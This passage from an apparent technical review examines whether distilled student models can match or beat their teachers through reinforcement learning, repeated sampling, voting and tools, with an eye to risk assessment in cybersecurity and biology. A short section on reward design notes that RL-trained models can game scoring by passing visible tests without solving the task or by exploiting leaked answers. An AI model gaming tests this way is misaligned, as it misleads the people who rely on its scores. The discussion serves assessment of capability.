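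Ordinary on-policy distillation usually leaves a smaller student below its teacher. The 8-billion-parameter student in Fang and colleagues' study reached 89% of its teacher's score, close to the 92% that *Solving Without Stopping* recorded for its largest student. A student can match its teacher when the teacher is a further-trained copy of the student, as in the last row of the table. The students that passed larger teachers had an extra source of information and considerable ability that their starting scores did not show. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the two larger students had coverage of 73.6% and 64.6% before training, above the teacher's 59.5% pass@1 without thinking mode. Plain imitation took them only to 54.9% and 44.0%, which leaves room for a method that learns from a verifier, such as reinforcement learning after distillation.

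### What changes when the teacher is closed

The students that surpassed their teachers in these studies had open-weight teachers. Ordinary on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token the student writes, and closed services largely withhold those probabilities. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) describes proprietary teachers as accessible only through their outputs. The student and teacher must also normally divide text into the same tokens. Fang and colleagues could pair a Qwen3 student with MiMo-7B only because the two vocabularies were nearly identical, and still had to exclude the tokens that differed.

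Some methods need only the teacher's text. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, the teacher reads a student's failed solution, finds the step where it went wrong and writes possible corrections. The student then learns from the corrections it is most likely to be able to reproduce. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, the student learns to prefer the teacher's response to a weaker model's. Such methods recover part of the benefit of on-policy distillation, but a written correction carries less information than a probability for every token.

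A developer could also distil a closed model into a large open-weight model using text alone, then use the open model as the on-policy teacher for smaller students. *Dr. OPD* reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 used on-policy distillation with their own teachers, combining several specialised models into one. How much of the closed model's ability reaches the final student would still depend heavily on the first step, in which the open model learns only from text.

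## Can reinforcement learning after distillation take the student further?

Imitation holds a student near its teacher because the teacher's own probabilities are the training target. In reinforcement learning, the target is a high score from a verifier. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, training tries to maximise

average reward = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

where p₁ is the student's probability of solving the first task, p₂ the second, and so on for all N tasks. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that this average is simply pass@1 on the training tasks. The teacher's probabilities do not appear in the formula, so its maximum is 100% whether the teacher solves 90% of the tasks or 20%. The teacher still matters, because distillation determines where the student starts.

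### One update, step by step

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compares a model's attempts at a task with one another. Here is one update for a group of eight attempts:

1. The student makes eight attempts at the same task.
2. The verifier gives two of them a score of 1 and the other six a score of 0, so the group mean is 0.25.
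3. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure.
4. Most versions then divide by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. The result is the attempt's advantage.
5. The training software changes the student's parameters so that the tokens in the two successes become more likely and those in the six failures less likely, in proportion to the advantages.

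As a formula:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If six of the eight attempts had succeeded, each success would have received only +0.58. Rare successes therefore count for more than common ones.

*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training signal in reinforcement learning is coarse. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, although only a few may have decided the outcome. If a correct solution includes a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too, and it takes many attempts to average out such accidents. On-policy distillation gives finer feedback, but it steers the student towards the teacher.

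### Why distillation helps first

If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0 and the student learns nothing from the task. It also learns nothing if all eight succeed, because every advantage is again 0. For a task the student solves 1% of the time, the chance of eight failures is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. At a success rate of 20%, it falls to 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

| Student's success rate per attempt | Share of groups of eight that give no signal |
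|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

Distillation that raises a student's success rate on a task from 1% to 20% makes informative groups about eleven times as common. Without distillation, the developer would spend most of the computing budget on attempts that don't improve the student.

Reinforcement learning can even make a model worse at hard tasks, because easier ones supply nearly all of the updates. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) recorded how often a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved each of 7,500 mathematics problems in 256 attempts, then trained it on those problems with GRPO. Its success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on problems it had solved 65 to 128 times, but by only 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times. After training, it failed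 every attempt on about one in six of the separate test problems that it had previously solved one to four times.

### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates ability or only makes existing ability reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the sceptical case to which most later work responds. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the versions before reinforcement learning) caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the mathematics test Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128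 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses do not explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

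DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by contrast, an open model that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger model's solutions, clearly beat its base model whether given few attempts or many. Kim and colleagues attributed the difference to new knowledge. When they trained a student only on a teacher's solutions to problems the student could already solve at least occasionally, its pass@1 rose without a matching rise in coverage. DeepSeek's distilled model improved on both, though part of that contrast may be due to the amount of data it learned from, about 800,000 teacher outputs. Still, the two studies suggest that distillation widens the range of tasks a student can solve, while reinforcement learning makes it solve them more often.

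### Three replies to the sceptics

Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in coverage can hide real gains. A model that solves a problem one time in eight is practically certain to solve it within 256 attempts, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256. The training can still narrow the model's range of answers and so hurt its performance on other problems. They tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times in a row. During ordinary training, the model became able to solve some of these but lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems it could solve before.

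They then trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on two difficult tests. Ordinary GRPO would have learned nothing from eight failed attempts, because it subtracts the group's mean score and every attempt scored the same. The researchers instead gave each failure a score of −1 without subtracting the mean, so training pushed the model away from its usual wrong answers and left more probability for other answers. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems, and the refined method left pass@256 almost unchanged on two larger tests.

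It is also hard to prove that the base model could not solve a problem. Kim and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%. A problem that looks newly solvable may therefore be one that the base model would have solved on its five-hundredth attempt. The distinction matters little in practice to a user who can make only a few attempts.

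Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when the researchers continued for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau. Higher accuracy does not by itself show wider coverage, though, and some of the study's results support the sceptics. On 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards, the untrained model solved every problem at least once within 64 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic. It selects training problems by whether the model can solve them in a large number of attempts, and cites work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what models could solve.

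The third reply is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested models on predicting the result of operations on strings of text. They report that a model which already knows separate operations can learn through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of another, and they count this as a new skill. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this finding with an experiment in an artificial language, where the researchers knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved beforehand, even when given far more attempts.

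However, a model may need to see some examples of combining skills before reinforcement learning can improve that ability. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five parts. A model that knew every individual part but had seen no examples of chaining did not improve at all. A distilled student may be better placed than either experiment suggests, because a strong teacher's solutions to long problems contain many such examples.

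Training on combined problems can produce large gains. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to the first became an input to the second. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems. Long cybersecurity tasks also require a model to build each step on the last, so results on chained problems may predict performance on these tasks better than results on single mathematics questions.

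### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The studies disagree partly because they used different tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled both what a model saw in pretraining and what it practised afterwards. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had covered the task lightly and the practice tasks were at the edge of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues used school mathematics and ordinary programming, which make up much of the text that models learn from, whereas Yuan and colleagues used tasks that models had rarely seen.

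*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly improved pass@1. A developer who wants to widen a distilled student's coverage should therefore use new tasks for reinforcement learning.

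Results from agents are mixed. *KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model, to search for information. After three rounds of training, the better of two attempts by the trained model scored higher than the best of sixteen by the original. This is strong evidence of a practical gain, but sixteen attempts may be too few to show whether training expanded coverage, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments sometimes needed tens or hundreds to catch up. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 software tasks that a model had failed before reinforcement learning. The median failed attempt already passed 86% of the tests for the required change, so much of the later improvement may have come from finishing work that was nearly right.

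Other recent work supports the sceptics. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a way to protect a model's coverage during training, but argues that widening it requires something more, such as distillation, search or tools. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines how models represent arithmetic errors internally and concludes that training changes their answers rather than those representations. Overall, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability on familiar kinds of problem, but can add ability when the task is unfamiliar, the model sometimes succeeds at it, and the training rewards new combinations of skills.

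### Why the sceptical view still lets a student win

A student can exceed its teacher even if, as sceptics argue, reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already solve. Suppose a teacher solves 60% of tasks in one attempt, while its student solves 45% in one attempt and 80% within 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning turned half of the 35-point gap between the student's two rates into first-attempt successes, the student would solve 62.5% in one attempt without solving any task it couldn't already solve within 256.

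The coverage has to be well above the teacher's score, because training converts only part of it. Across the algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. The results that Chen and colleagues report for a 7-billion-parameter model show how much the conversion depends on difficulty:

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@256 before | Pass@1 after GRPO | Share of the difference converted |
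|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 96.2 | 77.5 | 41% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 78.5 | 39.6 | 22% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 53.3 | 10.8 | 7% |

On OlympiadBench, this training would have taken the model past a teacher that scored 35% but not one that scored 50%, although the model's coverage was far above both scores.

The same reasoning gives a rough forecast for the two larger students in *Solving Without Stopping*, which still scored below their teacher after plain imitation. For the largest to match its teacher, reinforcement learning would need to convert about a quarter of the difference between its score after distillation and its earlier coverage, which is within the range in the table. The next student would need about three quarters. An assessor can make this estimate before the reinforcement learning begins, though conversion rates from one model and one subject are only a loose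 guide to others.

### A distilled student that passed its teacher at programming

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia report the clearest case of a student overtaking its teacher after reinforcement learning, in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, and trained it on a large set of solutions written mostly by DeepSeek-R1 and its update, DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 671 billion parameters. They then applied reinforcement learning in stages: human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, programming and software repair. No question appeared in both the distillation and the reinforcement learning data.

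| Test | After distillation | After reinforcement learning | Teacher (R1-0528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 66.1 | 77.5 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 63.1 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, easy | 57.7 | 68.9 | 63.9 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, medium | 7.0 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 81.1 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 34.5 | 43.1 | 57.6 |
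| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.3 | 69.6 | 81.0 |

On LiveCodeBench v6, distillation alone left the student 10.2 points behind its teacher. Reinforcement learning then added 11.5 points, closing 113% of that gap and putting the student ahead. On GPQA-Diamond, it closed only 10% of the remaining gap. Part of the difference is that none of the stages trained specifically on science questions. A pass-or-fail score also doesn't supply missing facts, so a student that lacks knowledge has little to gain from more practice. This matters in hazardous domains because some tasks depend mainly on problem-solving and others on specialist knowledge.

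The comparison is good but not fully matched, because *Nemotron-Cascade* uses officially reported scores for other models where they exist, while the student's scores come from Nvidia's own tests, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The student's leads on the two main LiveCodeBench versions, which cover overlapping periods, are also small. Yue and colleagues count 279 problems in their copy of version 5, which would give the student's score a standard error of about 2.5 points, nearly as large as its lead. The results establish that a much smaller student caught up with its teacher at competitive programming, and suggest that it moved slightly ahead.

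In 2026 Nvidia combined reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from several teachers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that the resulting 30-billion-parameter model outperformed the company's own 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super and reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Outperforming a larger related model does not show that a student can outperform its teacher.

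### Distillation, reinforcement learning or both?

Two studies tested distillation and reinforcement learning separately and together, and reported the teacher's scores alongside the students'. The first three rows below come from *Distilled Reinforcement Learning* and show averages over ten mathematics tests. The last row comes from *KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and shows an average over six. "Distillation" here means on-policy distillation.

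| Student | Teacher | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Best combination | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 46.3 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 39.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 46.5 | 59.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 31.7 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-8K | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 51.4 | 56.1 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 72.5 |

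The best combination beat either method alone for all four students. Only the largest student matched its teacher, scoring 58.96% against the teacher's 58.98%. It scored higher on five of the ten tests, lower on four and the same on one. The other three students closed between 27% and 35% of the gap, so a good method did not make up for a large difference in size.

How distillation and reinforcement learning are combined makes a considerable difference. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on both objectives at once, it scored 56.4%, below reinforcement learning alone. In their better method, the verifier's result determines whether an attempt earns credit or a penalty. Tokens that the teacher favours get a larger share of the credit in successful attempts, while failed attempts receive the ordinary penalty. Applying the teacher's preferences to failures as well lowered the average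 by 8.8 points, because the heaviest penalties then fell on the tokens the teacher favoured. *KDRL* reached its best score by starting with strong guidance from the teacher and gradually reducing it, so that the verifier's reward mattered more towards the end.

On one of the tests, the HMMT 2025 mathematics competition, the student narrowly passed its teacher by becoming more reliable. Before this training, the student, Qwen3-4B, solved 13.4% of the problems in one attempt and 35.0% within sixteen. The teacher solved 25.6% in one attempt. Reinforcement learning alone raised the student's single-attempt score to 27.4%, and the combined method raised it to 28.9%. The lead is too small to mean much by itself, but both scores are below the 35.0% that the student could already reach within sixteen attempts.

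The two studies also show how much a score depends on the test conditions. Before further training, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 67.6% on MATH-500 in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning* and 83.9% in *KDRL*. This 16-point difference, for the same model on the same questions, is larger than almost every gain in the table. Comparing a student's score from one study with a teacher's score from another could therefore give the wrong answer about whether the student beat the teacher.

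### When the second stage achieved little

Reinforcement learning after distillation sometimes barely changes the student's score. In *RLKD*, Xu, Pang and colleagues applied GRPO with 3,200 examples to DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Its score on AIME 2024, averaged over 64 runs, went from 52.4% to 52.3%. A reward for following the structure of a teacher's reasoning brought it to 53.6%. The results do not include DeepSeek-R1, the model's original teacher, so they do not show how much of the gap between the two remained.

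Much more extensive reinforcement learning produced a larger gain in the same distilled model. The resulting model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, is the teacher in the last row of the table above. *KDRL* lists it at 69.8% on AIME 2024, against 55.5% for the distilled model.

There is little evidence from closed teachers, and the only study here that scored teachers and student on the same test is weak. In a bachelor's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Training Small LLMs by Distillation*, Li (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on answers from GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4, then applied reinforcement learning (GRPO). On 200 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, the teachers scored 93.5% and 94.5%. The student scored 47.8% before training and just over 49% after distillation from either teacher. After reinforcement learning, the student distilled from GPT-4.1 scored 46.3% and the one distilled from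 Claude scored 49.8%.

With 200 questions the standard error is about 3.5 points, so none of the changes is distinguishable from chance. The reinforcement learning stage used only 100 tasks and groups of three attempts. The starting score is also suspiciously low for a model of this size, since a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 75.1% on the full test in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning*. The thesis shows that a very small second stage is unlikely to help, but it provides little evidence about what a well-funded developer could achieve.

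The Nvidia result better shows what is possible with a closed teacher, because its first stage needed only the teacher's written answers. The combined methods in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning* and *KDRL* would be harder to use because they need the teacher's probability for every token, which closed services largely withhold. The method in *RLKD* needs only the teacher's written reasoning.

### What successful training requires

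The first requirement is a reliable verifier, and it must be most accurate when the tasks are hard. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and also 10% of wrong ones. If the student solves half of its tasks, about one in eleven rewarded attempts is wrong. If it solves only 5%, about two in three are wrong, and training mostly reinforces mistakes. Reliable verifiers are much scarcer in biology than in programming, although Biomni-R0, a biomedical agent, shows that this kind of training is possible for some biological tasks.

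The reward must also be hard to game. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a high score, including behavior that exploits faults in the scoring. A student model trained on programming tasks can learn to pass the visible tests without solving the general problem, and an agent that finds a leaked answer gets the same reward as one that does the work. A milder version of this problem affects many published results. Chen and colleagues found that the base model's scores rose on every test when they accepted a correct final answer anywhere in the response, so part of the usual gain comes from learning where to put the answer. To test whether a student has become more dangerous, an assessor should therefore use new tasks and a different verifier from the one used in training.

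The tasks must be neither trivial nor impossible for the student, so the right selection changes as it improves. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, problems that the model solved at least seven times in eight grew from 16% to 64% of the training weight. The model's score on separate test problems stopped rising after five of the twenty rounds. A developer who keeps the same tasks will eventually be training the student on problems it can already solve.

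Computing power is the last constraint. That experiment required more than a million attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model, each at most about 3,000 tokens long. An attempt at a simulated network intrusion can involve hundreds of actions and a separate copy of the network, so the same number of attempts would take far more computing power. Distillation makes early successes more frequent, which reduces the computation needed but does not eliminate it.

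The developer of the closed model can meet the same requirements, usually with more computing power and a stronger starting point. The Qwen3-8B teacher in the table had already been through reinforcement learning, and the best student only matched it. Further training can make a student better than the version of the teacher it learned from, while the developer improves its newest model in the same way.

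## What do repeated sampling, voting and tools add?

A user can raise a finished model's score without further training by letting it try again, taking the most common of several answers, or giving it tools. Anyone who downloads an open-weight student can do all three. Some students that score below their teachers on a single attempt have outscored them with these methods, though usually in comparisons that allowed the teacher only one attempt.

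### Why two attempts can beat a better model

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Its chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A student with a 0.3 chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, just above a teacher with a 0.5 chance in one. With four attempts, the student's chance rises to 0.76.

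The formula describes a single task. A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, and the average doesn't determine how much retries will add. If the student scores 0.3 because it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, more attempts add nothing. The correct method, which *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out, is to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results.

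*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives a less extreme example. A model solves half of its tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, so it averages 0.5. A second attempt raises the probability of success to 0.99 on the easy tasks and 0.19 on the hard ones, for an average of 0.59. Applying the formula to the average of 0.5 would give 0.75.

Real tests behave much like this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average of 27% of 128 mathematics problems per attempt. If the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems.

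Each additional success also costs more, because the early attempts solve the easy tasks. Huang analysed four recorded runs of GPT-5 on 500 software tasks in the OpenHands scaffold. GPT-5 solved 59.7% in one attempt and 70.0% within four. Each success on the first attempt cost about $0.70, while each additional success from the fourth cost about $10.

More attempts keep raising a model's score only if it has a small but nonzero chance of solving many hard tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the steady gains researchers often observe depend on how many tasks have success rates close to zero. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) gave the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each task in a software test. Its score rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, above the 43% that was then the best single-attempt result by any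 system. An assessor could not have predicted this rise from the pass@1 of 15.9%, and so needs success rates for individual tasks.

### What a faulty verifier does to the gain

Someone holding 250 candidate answers still has to find the right one. Iyengar derives a formula for doing so with an imperfect verifier. Let t be the probability that the verifier accepts a right answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. It then accepts any given attempt with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the user picks at random among the accepted answers, then

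chance of success after N attempts = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The term in the right-hand brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as attempts increase. The fraction tp / s is the share of accepted answers that are right, and extra attempts don't change it. The table applies the formula to a verifier that accepts every right answer.

| Model's success rate per attempt | Wrong answers accepted | One attempt | Ten attempts | Unlimited attempts |
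|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | 30% | 97% | 100% |
| 30% | 1% | 30% | 95% | 98% |
| 30% | 10% | 30% | 80% | 81% |
| 5% | none | 5% | 40% | 100% |
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 39% | 84% |
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 27% | 34% |

As in training, a verifier that wrongly accepts one answer in ten does the most harm on tasks the student rarely solves. Here it keeps the student at 34% no matter how many attempts the student makes.

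*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same limit in programming. Models retried until a solution passed a short set of tests, and that solution was then checked with a more thorough set. For some weaker models, even the solutions that passed the short tests were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so no number of retries could let them catch up. With a penalty for each wrong solution accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

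Adding more verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a mathematics test were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one barely changed the results on that test, although it raised scores by up to 4.8 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

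*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) cites reliable verifiers as one reason repeated attempts work well in offensive cybersecurity. Much of biology lacks such verifiers.

### When voting helps and when it hurts

Majority voting needs no verifier because it takes the most common final answer among several sampled solutions to a question. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method for language models, using up to 40 worked solutions per question. Voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

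Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model votes nine times independently. The right answer wins if it gets at least five votes:

chance that the majority is right = Σ C(9, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(9 − j), for j from 5 to 9

Here C(9, j) is the number of ways that j of the nine votes can be right. Voting favors the answer the model gives most often, so an accuracy of 0.6 rises to about 0.73, and an accuracy of 0.4 falls to about 0.27.

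When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over seven wrong answers, the right answer will win nearly every large vote, because each wrong answer gets only 10%. The right answer will lose if the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that accuracy approaches a fixed limit as the number of votes grows. This limit is roughly the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the mathematics problems above, Iyengar reports that voting accuracy levels off near 43%, while coverage reaches 98%. On more than half of the problems, the model sometimes gives the right answer but gives a particular wrong answer more often.

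The calculation for nine votes assumes that errors are independent. Attempts by one model share its training, and so do attempts by different models to a considerable degree. If γ is the correlation between voters' errors, *Odds Law* (2026) gives the number of independent votes that n correlated ones are worth as

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

At a correlation of 0.1, nine votes are equivalent to five independent votes, and a thousand are equivalent to about ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models that were each right about 68% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72% of the time. The average correlation was 0.39, which by the formula makes nine votes equivalent to about two. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Someone using a student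 model may therefore gain little by adding votes from other open models, particularly if those models learned from the same teacher.

### Distilled students that passed their teacher through selection

The clearest case is OpenReasoning-Nemotron, a family of four student models that Nvidia released in July 2025. Nvidia's *OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B* says they were trained only to imitate five million responses from DeepSeek-R1-0528, without reinforcement learning. The teacher is an open-weight model, but training them required only its written answers, as in the first stage of *Nemotron-Cascade*.

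Nvidia tested the students with one attempt, with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and with GenSelect, in which the student reads several of its own solutions and chooses the best. GenSelect also works for programs, where voting fails because two correct programs rarely have the same text. The table compares the scores of the largest student, which has 32 billion parameters, with the single-attempt scores that DeepSeek published for the teacher.

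| Test | Student, one attempt | Student, 64 votes | Student, GenSelect | Teacher, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 89.2 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 87.5 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 73.8 | 86.7 | 96.7 | 79.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 70.2 | not applicable | 75.3 | 73.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 11.8 | 13.4 | 15.5 | 17.7 |

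The student trails its teacher on all five tests with one attempt but leads on four of them with GenSelect. Those leads are small except on HMMT, where the student solves 29 problems against about 24. Each mathematics test has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Nvidia says that with GenSelect the student also surpasses the closed model o3 in mathematics and programming, though o3 was not its teacher.

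Selection did not lift the students above the teacher on every test. The 7-billion-parameter student also passed the teacher on HMMT, with 90.0%, but reached only 67.7% on LiveCodeBench. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored far below the teacher on all three mathematics tests. Even the largest student scored below the teacher on Humanity's Last Exam, which requires a lot of specialist knowledge. If a student lacks a fact, usually none of its 64 attempts will contain it.

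If their answers are equally long, 64 attempts by the largest student take roughly 55 times as much computation as one attempt by the teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528, which uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The student's practical advantage is that it needs far less memory, so it runs on much cheaper hardware.

An earlier Nvidia project gave the teachers some of the same help as the students. The students in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) learned mathematics from solutions by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On a combined set of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.1% and QwQ-32B 67.6%, each by voting over 64 attempts. The best student scored 76.6%, but it could also run code and use GenSelect. With the same help, a student with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 65.6%, between its two teachers. Voting alone did not bring the teachers level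 with the best student, but the study doesn't show what they would have scored with code and GenSelect as well.

### Which weaknesses do tools repair?

Access to information helps a student that lacks facts. A search engine or a library of documents might improve its score on a test such as Humanity's Last Exam, where voting added less than two points. Stored notes helped in the same way in a cybersecurity test, where they closed a third of GPT-5-Mini's gap to GPT-5. But the student must still recognise which document matters and apply it correctly, and some practical skills, such as those of an experienced laboratory worker, are hard to learn from documents.

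Running code or experiments helps a student that makes mistakes it cannot detect by reasoning, but the effect on small models can be uneven. Nvidia reports that when the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics student wrote and ran code, its single-attempt accuracy on HMMT problems fell from 39.9% to 37.2%, while its accuracy with 64 votes rose from 53.6% to 60.7%. Tools can also verify answers. *T1* (2025) uses them this way with small models and proves, for a simplified case, that a more accurate verifier makes the selected answer more likely to be right.

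Even simple feedback can be valuable. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six closed models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when they were not. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test in which the models could already run code. Repeated submissions there added 16.0 points with the feedback and 12.7 without it.

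Memory helps a student model that loses track of a long task. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many scaffolds replace the older part of the record with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold did this whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, which allowed single runs of up to 30 million tokens. Wei and colleagues found that, without such a system, the model's reading limit could restrict long runs. Their agent also tended to get stuck repeating the same command, and longer runs alone did little to fix this.

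### How far cybersecurity scores rise with the budget

Wei and colleagues tested how much a person with little money could improve an open-weight agent. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct and, in one attempt, solved 58% of 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for secondary-school students. Several methods improved it within eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. In the best method, the model revised its own instructions after each failure, which worked better than starting afresh. This raised the score to above 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%, without help from a stronger model or outside expert.

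The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from 36 easy tasks. The study also shows that training can reduce the value of retries. The researchers trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs. Moderate training improved its results at every number of attempts tested, but twice as much training made its attempts more alike and lowered its score when it had many attempts. Strict filtering similarly reduced coverage in the distillation experiments.

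The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave closed models much larger token budgets in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the tokens per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so stopping a test much earlier may save little money and miss real ability.

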